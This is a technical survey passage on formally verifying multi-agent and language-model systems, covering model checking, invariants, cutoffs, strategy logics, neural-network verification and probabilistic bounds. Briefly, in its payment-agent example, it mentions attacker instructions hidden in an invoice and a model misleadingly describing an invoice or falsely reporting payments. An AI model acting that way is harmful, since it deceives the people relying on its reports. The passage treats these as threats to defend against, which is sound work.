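One option is to bound the length of the runs, which is called bounded model checking. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, set out the usual method, which turns the search into a single logical formula. Write Init for the condition on the start state, Trans for the relation between a state and the next, and Bad for a violation of the specification. The formula is

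Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(s₀, …, sₖ).

A program called a SAT solver looks for states s₀ to sₖ that make the formula true. If it finds them, they are a counterexample of k steps. If there are none, the property holds for runs of that length, and the user can try a larger k. The original booking example has no solution for k = 4 but has one for k = 5. Finding no counterexample up to some k doesn't rule one out at step k + 1, unless every reachable state lies within k steps of the start. No run of the original booking example is longer than six steps, so searching up to k = 6 covers every run.

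The other option is to bound the system itself, for example to three agents, two messages in a queue and one change of date. TLC generally needs such limits because it checks a finite-state model of the specification (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*). But a bound can hide a fault. Suppose that, to avoid endless retries, the flight agent compares versions on its first attempt to book but not on its second. If the formal model allows only one change of date, the search misses the fault, because the only change has already happened by the time the first attempt fails. With two changes, the second can arrive during the second attempt, and the traveller gets a ticket for the wrong date.

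A limit on queue length needs similar care. If a queue in the formal model holds at most two messages and blocks the sender when full, the model has no runs with three messages waiting. It may also contain deadlocks that the real system, with its longer queue, does not have.

Checking small instances still finds many faults, since most of the concurrency bugs Lu and colleagues studied involved only two threads. But a search with three agents proves nothing about a system with four, so a claim about any number of agents needs an argument by induction.

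### Plans written by language models

So far, checks of language-model plans have covered only short ones. Dantas and colleagues say current systems can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, while the software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench take more than 100. The range is only a rough guide, because they attribute it in one place to Ramani and colleagues, who do not state how long their plans were, and in another to three different studies.

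A plan is probably hard to check because its actions can have several outcomes, not because it is long. Ramani and colleagues had a language model translate each plan into a formal model in which a counter steps through the actions in a fixed order. If every action has one outcome, a plan of 500 actions has a single run through 501 states, which any checker can handle. But if each action can succeed or fail, and later steps depend on which ones failed, 30 actions can lead to about a billion states and 100 actions to about 10³⁰. The same applies to agents that choose their next action only after seeing the result of the last one.

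Accuracy was a problem even for these simple plans. When GPT-5 wrote the formal models and a model checker judged them, 95.9% of the verdicts were right, excluding the 6.9% of cases that gave no verdict. When Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, it was right 99.6% of the time. The model checker's search was exhaustive for every verdict, right or wrong, but some of the formal models did not fully reflect the plan.

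*VeriPlan* (2025) uses a checker more modestly, to compare each state of a language model's plan with rules the user has confirmed. The user and the model both receive a list of broken rules, and the model then writes a new plan. In their review, Dantas and colleagues report that model checking improved both plan quality and user satisfaction in a study with 12 users. They found no study that measured how far such checks can scale when several agents run at once.

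### Model checking at Amazon

The best-known industrial use is at Amazon Web Services, where engineers have applied formal specification and model checking since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that they had used TLA+ on ten large systems. The engineers write down the design and model everything that can go wrong around it as further steps: network and disk errors, crashes and restarts, the failure of a whole data centre, and the actions of human operators. The model checker TLC then explores every order of these events and the system's normal steps.

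One of the systems was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had already tested the code with a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had run long stress tests on real hardware. He had also written informal proofs, which uncovered several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. TLC ran on ten machines with eight cores each. It found no fault in one small, complicated part of the algorithm, for an instance the team considered large enough to give high confidence. In the wider algorithm, it found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, interleaved with other work, could lose data.

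The shortest run that showed this fault had 35 high-level steps, so a search limited to 34 steps would have missed it. If just two steps were possible at each point, a test that chose between them at random would follow that exact run about once in 34 billion attempts. Other runs may lead to the same fault, which would improve the odds, but reviews and tests had not found the fault.

Another team's algorithm had a bug that surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC found the bug in seconds. When the engineer added the fix that the team had already reviewed, TLC found a different run with the same problem, and the team had to design a stronger fix.

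These are engineers' reports of their own successes, with no comparison group. The DynamoDB case is still strong evidence, because the same design had already gone through the usual reviews and tests. In another case, two engineers independently wrote quite different specifications of one algorithm, and both found the same critical bug. All of these results concern designs, and when colleagues asked how they knew that the code matched the design, Newcombe and his co-authors answered, "we do not know".

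The 2015 article said that engineers at all levels got useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks. Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled as more teams took it up, apparently because TLA+ looks more like mathematics than programming. The early users included volunteers who learned it in their evenings and weekends, and may not have been typical. Many teams now use P, a language that describes a system as state machines that send each other messages, and that also supports model checking. The team behind the storage service S3 used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs early. For the Aurora database, formal models in P and TLA+ helped engineers reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half without giving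 up any safety property.

Brooker and Desai also cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which mishandled non-fatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures examined. This supports including errors and recoveries in the formal model, even though each one adds states.

This kind of search misses one class of failure. A brief slowdown can make clients time out and retry, and the retries add load that keeps the system slow long after the original cause has gone. Each step is correct and the system still makes progress, so a checker may find no violation even though customers can get nothing done. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict such behaviour with their tools. Brooker and Desai now use simulation for it, and describe extending TLC with probabilities to estimate response times. Language-model agents that retry slow calls to the same provider could presumably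 get stuck in the same way.

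## How can a proof cover any number of agents and runs of any length?

The booking system has infinitely many states if version numbers can grow without limit or the operator can add agents at will, so a model checker cannot finish searching them. A proof by induction can still cover every run, however long.

### Inductive invariants

Such a proof rests on a condition called an inductive invariant. Write I(s) for "state s satisfies the condition", Safe(s) for the property to prove, and Init and Trans, as before, for the start condition and the relation between a state and the next. The proof has three parts:

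1. Init(s) ⇒ I(s). The condition is true at the start.
2. I(s) ∧ Trans(s, s′) ⇒ I(s′). Every possible step preserves it.
3. I(s) ⇒ Safe(s). It is strong enough to imply the property.

The repaired booking system now has any number of flight agents and change agents. D and V are the date and version number in the record, and dᵢ and vᵢ are the copies that flight agent i holds. A write replaces D and raises V by one in a single step. Comparing vᵢ with V and making the booking together form a single step too, and ordinary code books dᵢ whatever the language model's draft contains. The property to prove is still that no booking ever sets the flag.

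The obvious candidate for the invariant is that the flag is clear and, for every flight agent that holds a copy,

if vᵢ = V, then dᵢ = D.

The condition is that if the version read is the current version, the date read is the current date. This is true in every reachable state, but part 2 of the proof fails. Suppose the record is at version 3 and an agent holds a copy marked version 4 with the date 14 June. The condition holds because 4 is not the current version. If a change agent then writes 21 June and raises the version to 4, the condition fails because the versions match but the dates differ.

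No run reaches that state, since an agent cannot read a version number that the record has never had. But part 2 covers every state that satisfies the condition, reachable or not, so the invariant has to exclude this one explicitly. Adding vᵢ ≤ V is enough. At the start no agent holds a copy and the flag is clear, so the stronger condition holds. The table shows the check for each kind of step.

| Step | Effect | Why the invariant still holds |
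|---|---|---|
| Flight agent i reads | vᵢ becomes V and dᵢ becomes D | The copy is current |
| A change agent writes | D changes and V rises by one | Every copy now has a version below V |
| Flight agent i compares and finds vᵢ = V | It books dᵢ | The invariant gives dᵢ = D, so the flag stays clear |
| Flight agent i compares and finds vᵢ ≠ V | It discards its copy | There is one copy fewer to consider |
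| Any other step | Only an agent's progress changes | The invariant does not mention progress |

Part 3 follows directly because the invariant includes the clear flag. The argument doesn't depend on the number of agents, the number of date changes or the length of the run, so it holds for all values of each.

A faulty design makes the proof fail at a particular step. If comparing and booking are separate steps, dᵢ = D must stay true from when an agent passes the comparison until it books, but a change agent's write can make it false. The model checker found this fault as a six-step counterexample. The proof also fails if a change agent writes the date and the version number in two steps, in either order.

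Software can do much of the checking. *Parametrized Invariance for Infinite State Processes* describes solvers that can decide whether each condition holds for many kinds of data. Finding the invariant is usually harder, and a failed step, such as the one with version 4, is often the best clue to what the invariant is missing.

### Why no algorithm can do this for every system

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no program can decide, for every agent design, whether a property holds regardless of the number of agents, even when each agent has only finitely many states.

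*Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes the usual way to prove results of this kind, which uses a two-counter machine. This is a very simple computer that can raise or lower two numbers and test whether either is zero. Given enough time, it can carry out any computation. One agent acts as the machine's control unit, and n others each store a small part of the two numbers. Together they can imitate n steps of the machine before they run out of storage.

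The property to check is that the control agent never reaches the state "halted". If the machine halts after 5,000 steps, a system with 5,000 storage agents violates this property, but if the machine runs forever, no system of any size does. An algorithm that could decide whether such a property holds for all n could therefore decide whether an arbitrary computation halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

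The theorem shows that no single method works for all systems, but a particular system may still have a short proof, as the invariant above shows. Engineers can supply invariants by hand, use algorithms that sometimes give no answer, or restrict the design to a class of systems for which an algorithm always gives one.

### When a few agents settle the question for all

Some classes of system have a cutoff, a number c such that if the property holds with c agents, it holds with any larger number. A model checker can then verify infinitely many cases with a finite search.

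Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found a class of systems in which the cutoff is the number of agents that the property mentions. In this class, all agents run the same finite-state program. Each action is taken either by one agent alone or by all agents together, and an agent's own state determines which actions it can take. The specification may not use the operator "in the next state", which could be used to count the agents.

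In their example, robots move along parallel tracks, each with a position sensor that can be wrong by one place. A robot should halt inside a goal region, and it halts once its sensor reads 3 or more. One property states that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. A robot knows something if it is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that robot. The property involves two robots at a time, so the cutoff is two. The checker confirmed the property for two robots in under 0.1 seconds, which proves it for every larger number. Without the cutoff, a standard checker given 90 robots had not finished building the model after an hour.

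The proof compares a run of 90 robots with a run of two. Removing 88 robots from the large run leaves a valid run of two, because the robots' moves depend on each other only in joint actions, and fewer robots now have to agree to those. In the other direction, adding 88 robots that copy the first robot's moves turns the small run into a valid run of 90, because the copies are ready for a joint action whenever the first robot is. The two robots in the property can therefore behave in the same ways in either system.

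The booking system does not fit this class, because one agent's write changes what another agent can do next. *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2000) allows some influence of this kind, in that an agent may test whether some other agent is in a given state. The cutoff is then the number of states in the agent's program plus two. With one agent waiting in each state, every test that could succeed in a larger system also succeeds. For a program with 10 states the cutoff is 12, which gives up to 10¹² combinations of states, or 293,930 if the checker uses symmetry.

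These results may no longer hold after small changes in how agents communicate. Bloem and colleagues report cutoffs between 2 and 5 for agents in a ring that pass a token carrying no data, whatever program the agents run. If the token carries a value, verification becomes undecidable. It is also undecidable if agents can test both whether some other agent is in a given state and whether all others are.

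Even a known cutoff can be too large to use. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) includes a program with two loops in which one state is reachable only when the number of agents exceeds the product of the loop lengths. With loops of 7 and 11 states, reaching that state takes 78 agents, so checking every system of up to 77 agents would miss it. For agents that broadcast messages to each other, the cutoff can grow faster than any tower of exponentials.

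Most of these theorems require each agent to have a fixed, finite set of states. Language-model agents fit this requirement poorly because they pass text to each other and their behaviour depends on a growing conversation history. A cutoff can apply to the ordinary code around the language model, such as a locking protocol, if that code has only a few states.

### Proving agents one at a time

The invariant for the booking system covered all the agents at once. When different teams or companies write the agents, it helps to prove each one separately, on stated assumptions about the rest. This is assume-guarantee reasoning. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "agent M keeps guarantee G in any surroundings that keep assumption A". With F for the flight agent and C for the change agent, the basic rule is:

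⟨true⟩ C ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ F ⟨G⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ F ∥ C ⟨G⟩,

where F ∥ C means that the two run together and "true" means no assumption at all. In the booking system, A is the assumption that the date never changes unless the version number rises in the same step, and that the version number never falls. G is the guarantee that the flight agent never books an outdated date.

If the operator later adds a hotel agent that can edit the trip record, the flight agent's proof doesn't have to be repeated as long as the hotel agent maintains A. Nobody can guarantee this if the hotel agent has a general database tool and a language model chooses the commands. The operator can then make the database itself raise the version number on every write, so that ordinary code maintains A. Restoring an old backup would also break A, because it lowers the version number.

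Verifying each agent separately also avoids much of the state explosion, because each check involves only one agent and a short description of its surroundings. The hard part is then choosing assumptions strong enough for one agent's proof to work and weak enough for the other agents to satisfy.

Two agents often depend on each other, but the circular rule that infers both A and G from ⟨A⟩ F ⟨G⟩ and ⟨G⟩ C ⟨A⟩ is unsound in general. Let G be "the flight agent eventually books" and A be "the change agent eventually confirms". Suppose the flight agent books only after it sees a confirmation, and the change agent confirms only after it sees a booking. Both premises are true, but neither A nor G holds, because the agents can wait for each other forever.

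The circular argument becomes valid for safety properties if each agent must keep its own guarantee in its next step whenever the other's guarantee has held so far, and if only an agent's own steps can break its guarantee. If both guarantees hold at the start, no step can be the first to break either one. The agent taking that step would be breaking its own guarantee while the other's had held until then, which the first condition rules out. The argument does not extend to liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, because there is no first step at which they fail.

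### Deriving the agents from one workflow

Another approach is to write down the whole interaction once and generate each agent's program from it, so that the programs fit together by construction. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) do this for language-model agents in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. Their workflow language has messages from one agent to another, actions by a single agent, conditionals and loops. An action can be a language-model call, a tool call or a human decision, and the proof treats its result as unknown. Each conditional or loop has one agent as its owner, and only that agent decides which branch to take or whether the loop continues.

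Their introductory example has four participants. Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If it does, Planner sends the plan to a human Reviewer, who sends a critique to Orchestrator. Either way, Planner sends the plan to Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to Orchestrator. Orchestrator then writes a summary from the result and any critique.

Suppose a programmer writes the agents by hand and has each one process whichever message arrives first. When the plan needs a review, Executor may finish before Reviewer has opened the plan. Orchestrator then takes the result from its queue, although the workflow requires it to take the critique first, and the run can no longer complete the workflow correctly. Orchestrator cannot determine from the result whether a critique is still coming, because the decision to ask for one is private to Planner.

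The generated programs solve this with control messages. Planner sends its decision to Reviewer and Orchestrator, the other agents in the conditional, so Orchestrator can determine whether to wait for a critique. Such messages are unavoidable in general. For example, if one agent repeats a loop until its coin lands tails, and another has to perform one action per round, the second cannot determine when to stop unless the first sends it a message.

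The translation, which Bollig and colleagues call projection, goes through the workflow piece by piece. A message from X to Y becomes a send in X's program, a receive in Y's program and nothing in anyone else's. An action appears only in the program of the agent that performs it. For a decision, the owner's program evaluates the condition and sends the answer to the other agents involved, which wait for it before they choose a branch. The combined length of the programs grows at most in proportion to the length of the workflow times the number of agents.

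Bollig and colleagues prove that the generated programs have the same complete runs as the workflow, once one ignores the control messages. They also prove that the programs are free of deadlock:

for every partial run m, there is a complete run m′ that begins with m.

The difficult case is a workflow with two consecutive parts, because some agents may have started the second while others are still working on the first. A lemma shows that the agents still on the first part can always finish it consistently with what the others have already done. Bollig and colleagues checked all their results in the proof assistant Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof.

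The theorem establishes that a partial run can always finish, but not that it will. It assumes that loops end and actions return. If a language-model call never returns or a reviewer never responds, Orchestrator waits forever, and Bollig and colleagues leave handling such calls to future work. They also don't claim that every scheduler gives each agent its turn.

Freedom from deadlock also doesn't make a workflow safe. In the example, Executor can carry out the plan before Reviewer has read it, since the review affects only the summary. If the plan involves an irreversible payment, the designer should have Executor wait for Reviewer's approval, and projection will preserve that order. The theorem doesn't cover data outside the workflow either. A flight agent that reads a shared trip record through a tool can still book a flight for an outdated date, even if the workflow never deadlocks.

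A language model can write the workflow at run time, because the guarantee applies to any workflow that passes the automatic checks. Bollig and colleagues tried this with an arithmetic task in which a division by zero had to make the whole answer 0. GPT-4.1 produced a workflow that passed the checks at the first attempt in all 10 runs, but only 6 gave the right answer. The other 4 applied the rule only to the division and returned −10. Newer language models would probably do better, but their workflows could still contain this kind of error, because the checks do not cover whether a workflow does the intended task.

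### Progress and fairness

In the repaired booking system, the shrinking quantity for a liveness proof is the number of steps a flight agent still needs after the traveller's last change to the date. In the worst case, the agent holds an old copy and needs five more steps: finish the draft, fail the comparison, read again, draft again and book. Each of its steps reduces that number by one, and no other agent's step can increase it. The flight agent therefore books, as long as it keeps getting turns.

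That proviso is a fairness assumption. Without it, the formal model allows a run in which other agents take every step, and a checker would report that run as a counterexample. Weak fairness means that an agent that remains able to move eventually moves. This is enough here because nothing blocks the flight agent. Strong fairness means that an agent that keeps becoming able to move, even with interruptions, eventually moves. An agent waiting for a lock that others keep taking and releasing needs strong fairness, because it cannot move while another agent holds the lock.

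Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how a model checker can take fairness into account. A fairness assumption sets no deadline even when it is true, and whether it is true depends on the scheduler, the network and the company that runs the language model. If that company rejects low-priority requests whenever it is busy, an agent could in principle wait forever.

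Liveness is also harder to verify automatically when the number of agents is unlimited. Bloem and colleagues report that, for agents that communicate by broadcast, an algorithm can decide safety properties for every number of agents at once, but liveness properties are undecidable.

### What a group of agents can force

Every claim so far has concerned all runs of fixed programs. One may also want to know what some agents could bring about if they chose their actions well. Could two compromised agents force a payment, whatever the others do? Could the flight agent and the change agent always avoid an outdated booking, however the traveller behaves? Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced, can express such questions. The formula

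⟨⟨A⟩⟩ □ p

means that the group A has a joint strategy that keeps p true forever, against every possible behaviour of the agents outside A.

If every agent can see the whole state, a simple procedure decides this formula. It starts with all states in which p is true and repeatedly removes any state from which the group has no joint action that is certain to lead to a remaining state. It stops when there are no more states to remove. The group can keep p true from exactly the states that are left. Each round removes at least one state, so the procedure ends.

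According to Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, checking takes time linear in the size of the game and the length of the formula. It takes polynomial time with weak fairness and polynomial space (PSPACE) with strong fairness. These bounds depend on the number of states in the whole game, so state explosion remains a problem.

Real agents have imperfect information, meaning they see only part of the state. Such an agent must choose the same action in any two situations that look the same to it. If it also has perfect recall, its choice can depend on everything it has observed. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) proved that, under these two conditions, no algorithm can decide in general whether a system satisfies an ATL formula. Researchers had cited this result for years based on unpublished work.

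Dima and Ţiplea's proof needs only three agents. Given any Turing machine, they construct a finite game in which two agents can keep "ok" true forever exactly when the machine never halts. The third agent's choices split the game into many branches, arranged like the cells of the machine's tape. Each of the two cooperating agents cannot tell certain neighbouring branches apart, so it must take the same action in them. This carries information from cell to cell, and the two agents can keep "ok" true only by simulating the machine's computation correctly.

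Limiting memory restores decidability because if a strategy may depend only on the last few observations, the group has finitely many strategies, and a checker could in principle try them all. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies strategies with bounded recall, including strategies with no memory. A language model's context window is also finite, but there are far too many possible contexts for such a search.

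The other main restriction is on what each agent can observe. In *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved that checking is decidable for certain systems in which observation is hierarchical. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) defines observation as hierarchical when the agents can be ranked so that each observes at least as much as every agent below it. A supervisor who reads everything an assistant reads satisfies this condition, but two agents that each hold a private conversation with a different customer do not.

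A proof that a good strategy exists also doesn't show that an agent will follow it. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true valuation is provably the best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* reports a test of two language models in this type of auction, with 30 trials each. One model bid its exact valuation every time. The other usually bid close to its valuation, but matched it exactly in only one trial.

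## How can a proof include a language model?

A formal model of language-model agents needs a rule for what each call to the language model can return. The loosest rule allows any output of the right type. A stricter rule derives the possible outputs from the numbers inside the network. A third assigns probabilities to the outputs. Each option has drawbacks. Dantas and colleagues found no approach among their 38 studies that was at once sound (it never accepts a faulty system), complete (it never rejects a correct one), practical at scale, faithful to the meaning of the requirements and harmless to the agent's usefulness.

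### Allowing any output

Consider an agent that pays a company's invoices. Ordinary code accepts four requests from the language model: ask a human to approve a payment, make a payment, send a summary to the accounts department, or stop. The code ignores any other output. Humans approve payments on a web page that the language model cannot operate, and the code stores each approval with the payee and the amount. When the language model requests a payment, the code looks for an unused approval with the same payee and amount. If it finds one, it deletes the approval and makes the payment in a single step. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

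For any payee and amount, let G be the number of approvals that humans have given, U the number still unused, and N the number of payments made. The invariant is

N + U = G.

All three numbers start at zero. An approval raises U and G by one, and a payment raises N by one and lowers U by one. No other step changes any of them, whatever the language model writes. Since U is never negative, N can never exceed G, so the agent never makes a payment without an approval for it.

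This proof does not depend on the content of the outputs. Unlike a test result, it therefore holds for every prompt, including one with an attacker's instructions hidden in an invoice, and for every language model the operator installs later.

The claim "the summary is accurate" has no such proof. The formal model allows the language model to return any text, including "All invoices are paid" when none is, and a model checker would give that output as a counterexample even if it is very unlikely. Ordinary code can do part of the job. If it copies the total from the ledger into the summary, one can prove that the total is right, but not that the sentence around it is accurate.

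Liveness properties also fail if they depend on the language model producing a particular output. The model might write summaries forever and never request an approved payment. The operator can fix this by having the code make approved payments without waiting for a request.

The proven invariant only counts approvals, so it still holds if a human approves a fraudulent invoice because the language model described it misleadingly. The proof also requires a complete list of possible requests. If the agent has a tool that runs any command on a computer where the bank password is stored, the formal model must include payments made that way, and the proof fails. The main difficulty is therefore designing the system so that every decision that matters goes through ordinary code.

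*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies this idea to agents in general. It treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices within a finite-state machine. The machine for its test agent has about 120 states. The paper also offers 23 templates for safety requirements, some of which need to be used with care. For example, one requires human confirmation within k steps after a critical action, so a payment that a human confirms only after it is made would satisfy it.

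*AgentVerify* also tested its method only on recorded runs of an agent that used GPT-4-turbo and 15 tools. The method reached the right verdict in 13 of 15 scenarios. Dantas and colleagues classed the study as at high risk of bias.

### Bounds on what a network can compute

Proving something about a language model's output requires analyzing the network itself. A neural network computes weighted sums in layers and applies a simple function between the layers, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Verification checks whether any input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. The usual method, bound propagation, calculates a range for each number in the network, layer by layer.

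Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Suppose a vehicle brakes when y exceeds 1.5, and we want to prove that it never brakes for inputs in this range. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds on y are correct but too loose for the proof, because they include the case where a and b are both 1, which can never happen.

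One remedy is to split the range at zero. For x between −1 and 0, a is 0 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The other half gives the same bound. Another remedy is to keep track of how each unit depends on x. On this range, max(0, x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

Either argument proves the claim for infinitely many inputs without running the network once. For larger networks, the lines are usually less exact, and the tool also has to split the problem into cases. If N units could be either on or off, it may have to check up to 2^N cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

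Researchers have used such methods to prove properties of whole agents, as long as the networks were small. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied agents that use a ReLU network to choose actions in an environment that can respond to each action in several ways. They translated runs of bounded length into linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables for whether each unit is on. A solver searches for a run that breaks the specification. This is bounded model checking with the network included in the formal model. One test case was a prototype system that advises aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The same four researchers extended the method to several agents and to a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of aircraft could achieve together.

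The number of variables grows with the length of the run. Two aircraft with 300 units each need 6,000 yes-or-no variables for a run of ten steps. Akintunde and colleagues proved that if the length is unbounded, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system can reach a given state.

### How large a network can tools verify?

The best measure of current tools is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, the best of which combine linear bounds with splitting. The table lists some of the networks.

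| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |
| Image generators, some with transformer parts | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image classifier is the largest network in the competition, but some of its test cases let only a single pixel change (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

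The vision transformers are closer to language models, which are also transformers. Kaulen and colleagues say that the designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. These vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of small images correctly. The task is to prove that the classification stays the same when each colour value in an image changes by at most 1/255. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of the image classifier and more than 900,000 times the size of these transformers.

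Verification takes a lot of computation even for networks trained to make it easier. Ladner and colleagues describe one such image classifier that was right on 83.5% of test images. The winning tool proved that the answer was right and stayed right under small changes for 66.0% of the images. For 6.6%, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool completed the proof for only 60.3% of the images and ran out of time more than twice as often.

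Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The competition does not yet require tools to support a "holds" verdict with a proof that another program can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### Why prompts are harder than images

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, the number of prompts of length 100 is

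(10⁵)^100 = 10^500.

Nobody can test every possible input, but the number of inputs alone doesn't prevent a proof. In the vision-transformer task, each of the 3,072 colour values can stay the same or move one level up or down, which allows up to 3^3072, or about 10^1465, different images. A verifier can cover them together because they all lie in a small box around one picture, where the ranges stay narrow.

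Prompts do not lie in such a box. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, and the list of numbers that represents a token may be far from the list for any other token. Ranges wide enough to include every token would probably be too loose by the last layer to rule out any output. A language model also adds each token it produces to its input, so a reply of 100 tokens takes 100 passes through the network, with a choice of token after each pass.

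Theoretical results also make a general method unlikely. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given transformer encoder accept. Such encoders are close relatives of the networks in language models. The problem is undecidable for an idealized encoder that computes with unlimited precision. It is decidable for encoders that use fixed-width numbers, but in some settings it is still NEXPTIME-hard, so solving it takes more than polynomial time.

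One benchmark in the competition concerns language. It uses sentences in which users ask whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, from which a small network has to recognize the question. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box containing all their numbers. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in that box. Such a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it takes the language model's conversion of sentences into numbers as given. A small classifier of this kind could still screen messages before they reach an agent.

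### Bounds for a single prompt

When the prompt is fixed, the useful question becomes how probable an unwanted reply is. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token, and a random draw picks one. Apart from rounding, none of these probabilities is zero, so ordinary sampling can produce any text. A claim such as "The reply never reveals an account number" is therefore false for every language model.

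Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate guaranteed bounds on this probability. Their algorithm keeps a tree of partial replies and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose that, for some prompt, the first token is "Paid" with probability 0.6, "Account" with probability 0.3, and something else with probability 0.1. The algorithm extends "Paid" and finds that the reply ends there with probability 0.9. This gives a finished, harmless reply with probability 0.54. It then extends "Account" and finds that an account number (here a single token) follows with probability 0.8. Nothing later in the reply can undo the leak, so replies with total probability 0.24 break the rule. The remaining 0.22 is unresolved, and the probability of a harmless reply therefore satisfies

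0.54 ≤ P ≤ 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

These bounds take only three passes through the network, and further passes narrow them. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of extending the replies resolves everything above a given probability in fewer passes.

They tested five language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than those in the competition. They called a prompt safe if the reply satisfied the rule with probability at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. On 300 prompts designed to bring out toxic text, the method found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget, and used fewer passes. Checking a prompt took about two minutes.

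The method is much better at showing risk than safety. In a test of insecure code, it certified between 19 and 59 of the 300 prompts as safe, depending on the language model, and left between 120 and 161 undecided. A prompt certified as safe may still lead to a bad reply one time in ten.

The method is even more limited for agents. The replies had at most 32 tokens, and longer replies take more computation. The user also needs the probabilities of all tokens, which companies that sell access to a language model often don't disclose. The main difficulty is that an agent makes many calls, and each prompt depends on earlier outputs and on what the tools return. If every call fails with probability at most p, whatever happened before it, then a run of 20 calls fails with probability at most 20p. But this requires a bound that holds for every prompt that could arise during the run, and Wadhwa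 and colleagues bound the probability of failure for only one prompt at a time.

To draw conclusions about a collection of prompts, they verify each prompt in a random sample from it. For every language model in their privacy test, at least 42% of the prompts in the collection were risky, with 95% confidence. The bounds for each prompt are certain, but the 42% is a statistical estimate and holds only for that collection.

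### Probabilities from recorded runs

An operator who cannot see the token probabilities can estimate an agent's behaviour from its recorded runs. The usual model for this is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the chain is to reach a bad state.

Suppose the payment agent drafts its summary and reviews it before sending. In the recorded runs it reached the review state 1,000 times. It went back to drafting 200 times, sent an accurate summary 790 times and sent an inaccurate one 10 times. Let p be the probability that an inaccurate summary eventually goes out, starting from the review. It can go out at once, or after another draft that leads back to the review, so

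p = 0.01 + 0.2p,

which gives p = 0.0125. Real chains have many states and one such equation for each, and the checker solves them all together. This approach can therefore say something about accuracy, which the arbitrary-choice approach could not.

The solution is exact for a chain that was estimated from a sample. Ten failures among the 800 summaries sent are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6% to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Steps that never occurred in the sample are a greater danger. If the agent passed through a state 1,000 times without failing, the estimated failure probability there is zero, and the checker will report that no failure can come from that state. By the rule of three, the true probability may be as high as 0.3% per visit.

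A chain also leaves out most of an agent's history. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice on 10% of attempts. A chain with a single state for "reading an invoice" gives a probability of 0.1% that the agent misreads the same invoice three times in a row. If the agent always misreads the same 10% of invoices, the true probability is 10%. Adding states for different kinds of invoice reduces this error, but each state then has fewer recorded visits, so its estimate is less certain.

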